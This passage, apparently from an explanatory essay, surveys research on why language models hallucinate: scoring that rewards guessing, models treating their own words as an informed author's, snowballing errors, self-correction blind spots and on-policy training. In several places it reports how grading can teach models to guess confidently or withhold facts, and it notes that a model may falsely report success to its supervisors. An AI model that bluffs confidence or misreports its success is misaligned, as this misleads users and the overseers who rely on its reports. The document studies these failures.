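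The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the errors. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 100 questions like those in the birthday example, a model that guesses scores about 60.1, while one that admits ignorance scores 60. On four-option questions, guessing the unknown 40 would bring the score to 70. Developers who choose models by their scores will therefore tend to choose models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns

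$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only when $p > t$.

The statistical part is closer to Gao's argument than it looks. It assumes that the training text is mostly true, and the text could hardly contain so many correct birthdays unless someone had known them. The assumption therefore implies authors who knew the dates, although the proof doesn't need to mention them. The two accounts differ more over the withholding of facts. An imitator who knows more than the writer being copied learns to hide facts, as happened with the randomly placed "I don't know" labels, and a minimum rate of false statements doesn't explain that.

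A further experiment by Kang and colleagues directly supports the rival account's claim about grading. They trained models by reinforcement learning, with no answers to copy and so no better-informed author to imitate. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, a random guess among four options averaged −1.75, so guessing was better than abstaining, and the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" carried no penalty, they abstained.

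This also weakens Goldberg's claim that a model needs reinforcement learning to become truthful. Rewards, like demonstrations, can encourage guessing, and demonstrations adapted to what the model knows can discourage it. One reader commented on his post that in the tests of InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, models trained only on demonstrations made up fewer facts than those with further reinforcement learning, though another replied that this held only for the largest model. Models seem to learn from demonstrations to assert what they don't know, and may keep doing so after the demonstrations have been corrected because of how they are graded.

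### Reconstructing the missing thoughts

Engineers can also try to restore what the author left out. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats a web page as the short final product of a longer train of thought. In its first method, a stronger model reads a passage and writes background and reasoning that could have led to it. A smaller model then trains on the passage together with those thoughts. The smaller model solved 25.4% of the competition problems in MATH, compared with 5.7% after training on the same amount of raw text. Some of the gain may come from mathematics that the stronger model knew and the author never thought of.

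The second method needs no stronger model. Let $x$ be the passage and $z$ a possible thought. The current model reads $x$ and proposes several thoughts from a distribution $q(z \mid x)$. The program weights each by

$$\frac{P(z)\,P(x \mid z)}{q(z \mid x)},$$

selects thoughts in proportion to these weights, trains the model on the selected thoughts and the passage, and repeats the cycle. The weight is high if the model could have come up with the thought before seeing the passage and the thought makes the passage likely. A model with a billion parameters improved over at least three such rounds.

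The weight also shows which omissions this approach can repair. Suppose the model multiplies 17 by 24 correctly in one step with probability 0.1. If it instead writes 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, and gets each step right with probability 0.9, it reaches the answer with probability 0.73. A thought that states a stranger's birthday makes the date in the passage certain, but the model would produce that thought with probability only 1/365, so nothing is gained. If a stronger model writes such thoughts after reading the passage, it might teach the smaller model to invent dates in its reasoning instead of in its answer.

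For arithmetic, the thought a model infers need not match the author's. The author may have used a calculator, and the model still learns a way to get the right number. The match matters when someone wants to know what the author would have written in other circumstances. For example, "The hinge is excellent" could come from a customer who tested the hinge or from an advertiser who never saw it. Both explanations may fit the sentence equally well, but only the customer would have written something else if the hinge had been broken.

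## Language models that treat their own words as an author's

A customer who writes "The hinge is excellent" has usually tried the hinge, so the sentence is evidence about it. When a language model samples the same sentence, nobody has tried the hinge, and the sentence is evidence only of what the model already tended to predict. But the model receives both sentences as text, and it learned from people who had grounds for what they wrote, so it continues its own sentence as if someone who had tried the hinge had written it.

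In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is asked about a research paper, is uncertain who wrote it, and happens to answer "Maxwell". That answer becomes part of the model's input, and the model continues as if Maxwell's authorship were established. They call this *auto-suggestive delusion*. A person would make the same mistake by opening one of two boxes at random and expecting the prize to be inside because they had chosen that box.

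Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. Suppose the model gives Maxwell a probability of 0.3. People who name a paper's author have usually looked, so suppose they write "Maxwell" 98% of the time when he is the author and 2% of the time when he isn't. After reading the name in someone else's text, the correct probability is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.98}{0.3 \times 0.98 + 0.7 \times 0.02} \approx 0.95.$$

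After the model samples the name itself, the correct probability that Maxwell wrote the paper is still 0.3, because the model was equally likely to pick that name whoever the author was. But a model that has only learned to predict human text will use 0.95 in both cases. Seven times in ten, it will then describe the methods and earlier work of the wrong person.

Someone bluffing would also keep talking about Maxwell, to avoid contradicting himself. A false follow-up is therefore weak evidence that the model has drawn a conclusion from its own words. The model may have learned that writers are usually consistent. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) suggests instead that a false statement simply strengthens learned associations between words.

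### When the hidden factor is the author's skill

Douglas and colleagues describe a second failure, *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which the model chooses its next action as if someone less capable will choose the later ones. Their example is a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever the player picks next, and every other sequence loses.

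Suppose the training data comes from players who choose at random. Those who start with a heart win half the time, and those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model asked to play like a winner will therefore start with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would pick two more diamonds and win, because every winner who started with a diamond did that.

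The model as described wins 2/3 of its games. If engineers repeatedly retrain it on the games it wins, the odds of starting with a diamond double in each round, and its share of wins rises to 3/4 and then 5/6. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining eventually produces an optimal policy if the first policy gives every action some chance and the model can see the state of the game. In text, the same failure might lead a model to avoid a difficult proof it could complete, because most authors who attempted it failed.

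The researchers tested both failures with small models. In the first test, a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten settings are the same in every game and the other five change. The model trained on games by experts who knew the whole code, so it learned to predict that the padlock would open once the last switches had been flipped. The researchers then let it play, labelled its unsuccessful games as failures, and trained it on these games. Their measure of delusion, which compares the predicted chance of success with the true one, fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 is perfect. But the model found the code only slightly more often, in 17.1% of games instead of 16.3%. It had learned to predict that its guesses could fail, but it still had no information about the five changing settings.

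The second test used noughts and crosses. A model trained on all 255,168 possible games was asked to play like a winner against a random opponent, with a draw counting as half a win. Two rounds of training on its own games raised its score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first. When it went second, which it never did in the extra training, its score still rose from 0.62 to 0.68. The measure of incoherence did not fall consistently, although the theory guarantees a fall only in the long run. Neither test used a full-scale language model.

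Douglas and colleagues also suggest leaving these faults in place, or even encouraging them, to limit what a powerful model can do. But a model that wrongly predicts its own success may also report success to the people supervising it.

### Hallucinations that snowball

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence from full-scale models in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before doing any of the reasoning the question required. In one case, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 was not prime and factorised it as 13 × 745, which equals 9685.

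The researchers then started a new session to ask about each false claim in the models' explanations. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so the models had made many claims that they could recognise as false. However, the correct answer to these follow-up questions was "no", so a model that tended to say "no" would also have scored well.

Zhang and colleagues explain the false claims as the models staying consistent with their first answer. The evidence explanation predicts the same behaviour, since a person who writes that a number isn't prime usually has a factor in mind and goes on to give it. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Asking the models to reason before answering greatly improved their accuracy, because they no longer committed to an answer at the first word. But in about 95% of the cases GPT-4 still got wrong, its response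 contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

### Planting errors in the record

A more informative experiment changes the model's earlier answers and keeps the task the same. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a new answer as correct if it added the number properly, even if the previous total was wrong.

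Many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the record contained no errors, which is a weakness with long contexts. Adding errors reduced accuracy further. Very large models had almost no trouble with a long, correct record, but they also made more mistakes when the record contained errors, which context length alone can't explain.

Consistency doesn't explain it well either, because a model could keep a wrong total and still add the next number to it correctly. A better explanation is that the errors are evidence of a careless author, whom the model then imitates. The author's carelessness is a hidden factor, like the player's skill in the card game. Sinha and colleagues similarly attribute the effect to predicting the most likely continuation, and compare it to how models learn from examples in a prompt.

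In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) changed only who appeared to have made an error. The same wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as one minus the ratio of the model's success rate on its own errors to its success rate on the user's. A model that corrected 28% of its own errors and 80% of the user's would have a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training.

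So these models distinguish their own turns from the user's, but they correct errors in their own turns less often. This may be because the assistant's replies in human demonstrations come from people who usually knew the answer, which makes a statement in the assistant's turn stronger evidence than one from a user. A simpler explanation is that assistants in the training data hardly ever correct themselves. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets that Tsui examined, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however". Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error, but this doesn't show why they hadn't.

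Planted errors may also overstate the problem in ordinary use. When Tsui collected errors that models had made naturally and showed them to the models as if they came from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to recognise the rest from either source.

### Conversations with the model's answers removed

In long conversations, models have more of their own text to rely on. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task. When the same pieces appeared in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions caused little of the drop.

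The researchers also tried repeating what the user had said. The table gives the average percentage score on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instructions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
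| One piece per turn, then all the pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message gave GPT-4o all the information, yet it scored 14 points lower than when it received that message alone, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering its score. Laban and Hayashi suggest four causes, and relying too much on earlier answers is only one of them. The others are answering too soon, neglecting the middle of the conversation, and writing long replies full of assumptions.

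In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the model's own words by replaying 2,973 such conversations with five models. They kept the user's messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Splitting the instructions had lowered scores by 0.137 to 0.224, depending on the model, so removing the earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

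In a smaller set of 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 when the researchers repeated it to match the length of each original reply, so the gain did not come from shortening the conversation. The effect varied widely by task and model. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software tools but lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average score by 0.149.

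Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of the improvements were probably luck, because the researchers had chosen failed conversations and tried about six replacements in each. When they repeated 60 of the strongest interventions twice, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

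These results show that a model's own words can cause later errors, but not that the model treats those words as evidence. The model may instead confuse its early guess at what the user wants with the user's actual request. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the whole drop to this kind of misunderstanding between user and model. Li and colleagues' results fit that view if the replies they removed contained the misunderstanding.

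### Debates, documents and inserted sentences

Other studies show that context can change a model's answers, but they give less evidence about the effect of the model's own words. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral and political questions before and after activities such as debating and reading. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model, and Grok 4's shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read long political texts.

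Most of the new information in these tests came from other models or from documents. Changing an answer in response to a good argument may be sensible. Models' stated positions shifted less when they did their own research and took notes than when they read texts chosen for them. For GPT-5, the shift was 1.7% with research and 13.5% with reading. If self-written text were the main cause, one might expect research to produce the larger shift, although the material also differed.

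Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid to a key, a door and a goal. They stopped its reasoning partway, added a sentence saying that its second choice of move was correct, and made it choose immediately.

| Probability of the move the model would eventually have made | Switched to the move in the added sentence (%) |
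|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100.0 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0 |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5 |

A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. One would expect this pattern if the model treated the sentence as evidence, since the same evidence should change an uncertain choice more easily than a confident one. But the researchers wrote the sentence, and the model may have followed it as a suggestion or instruction. The model also had no chance to reconsider, so the experiment does not show whether it would have noticed the mistake with more time.

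A clearer test would tell the model how its earlier sentence was produced. Suppose the model is told that a program drew "Maxwell" at random from a list of names, and must then estimate the probability that Maxwell wrote the paper. A good predictor of human text should ignore a name drawn at random. If the estimate still rises, word association or a habit of agreement is the better explanation. If the name raises the estimate only when its origin is unstated, the model is probably treating the name as an informed author's statement.

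### When the prompt contains the answer

A detailed prompt can remove the delusion by showing the model what the author knew. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem is less serious when observations are rich enough to identify the task.

Suppose the prompt in the Maxwell example includes the paper's title page, which names Faraday. The model now gives Maxwell a probability of 0.001. If it writes "Maxwell" by accident, the probability rises only to about 0.05 under the earlier formula, so the model will probably correct itself. If the page names Maxwell instead, the probability starts near 1 and the model's own sentence hardly changes it.

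A longer prompt helps only if it contains the right information. In the running-total task, the prompt contained every number the model needed, yet errors in the record still made it less accurate. Those errors suggested a careless author, and the list of numbers gave no evidence against this. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier conversation reduced the problem. Engineers can also start a new conversation with all the user's requirements in one message, a condition in which Laban and Hayashi's models did well.

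Results from outside the model can help in a similar way. If the model writes a program and runs it, an error message is evidence about the program, unlike the model's earlier claim that the program works.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model always predicts the next token from a human author's text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer, the answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring choices more likely. Training therefore includes the model's own mistakes. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes the text and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token. This is close to DAgger, with the teacher in place of the expert.

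In the Maxwell example, the teacher needs information that the student lacks. A teacher without the title page may also treat the student's "Maxwell" as an informed statement, and would then teach the student to continue the mistake. A teacher with the title page would continue the answer when Maxwell is right and retract it when he isn't. Over many such questions, the teacher retracts the answer 70% of the time, so the student learns to assign its own guess a probability of 0.3. The student still can't name the right author, but it can learn to express uncertainty.

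Experiments on the running-total task offer some support for reinforcement learning. Qwen3 models trained with it to reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every previous answer was wrong as when none was. The corresponding models without reasoning got worse. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the models aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations, or that the models may have benefited from working out each turn afresh, without their earlier reasoning in view. The comparison changed both things at once, so it doesn't measure the effect of the training alone.

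Reasoning models also did worse in conversations. When instructions arrived in pieces, OpenAI's o3 lost 36% of its performance and DeepSeek-R1 lost 39%, about the same as other models. Laban and Hayashi point out that the reasoning models' replies were a third longer, and that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions. A model can recalculate a sum from a list of numbers, but if it has guessed what a user wants, it may need to ask the user.

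A model can also learn to correct its mistakes without training on them. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that demonstrations could include a wrong answer followed by an apology and a correction. Tsui later fine-tuned a model on 5,306 examples of error correction, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. This is ordinary cloning of authors who make mistakes and notice them. However, the blind-spot measure uses only answers that contain an error, so it can't detect a model that has also started to retract correct answers.

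*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) also credits reinforcement learning with improving self-correction, but notes that this doesn't explain why generating an error makes it harder to detect. None of these experiments compares how well copies of the same model recover from the same errors after being trained by cloning, reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. The case for on-policy training of language models therefore rests mainly on theory and on small tests such as the padlock.

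On-policy training works only if the feedback reveals the mistake. The padlock either opened or stayed shut, so the researchers could label every failed game. A person rating an answer about Maxwell may not check who wrote the paper. Suppose, for example, that raters approve of a confident answer unless they notice an error, and approve of an uncertain answer 60% of the time. If Maxwell is right 30% of the time and raters notice a fraction $c$ of the errors, a confident answer wins approval with probability

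$$0.3 + 0.7(1 - c) = 1 - 0.7c.$$

Confident answers get more approval than uncertain ones unless raters notice at least 57% of the errors. If raters notice only 20%, they approve of confident answers 86% of the time. Reinforcement learning would then teach the model to keep asserting that Maxwell wrote the paper, even though it has practised on its own mistakes.
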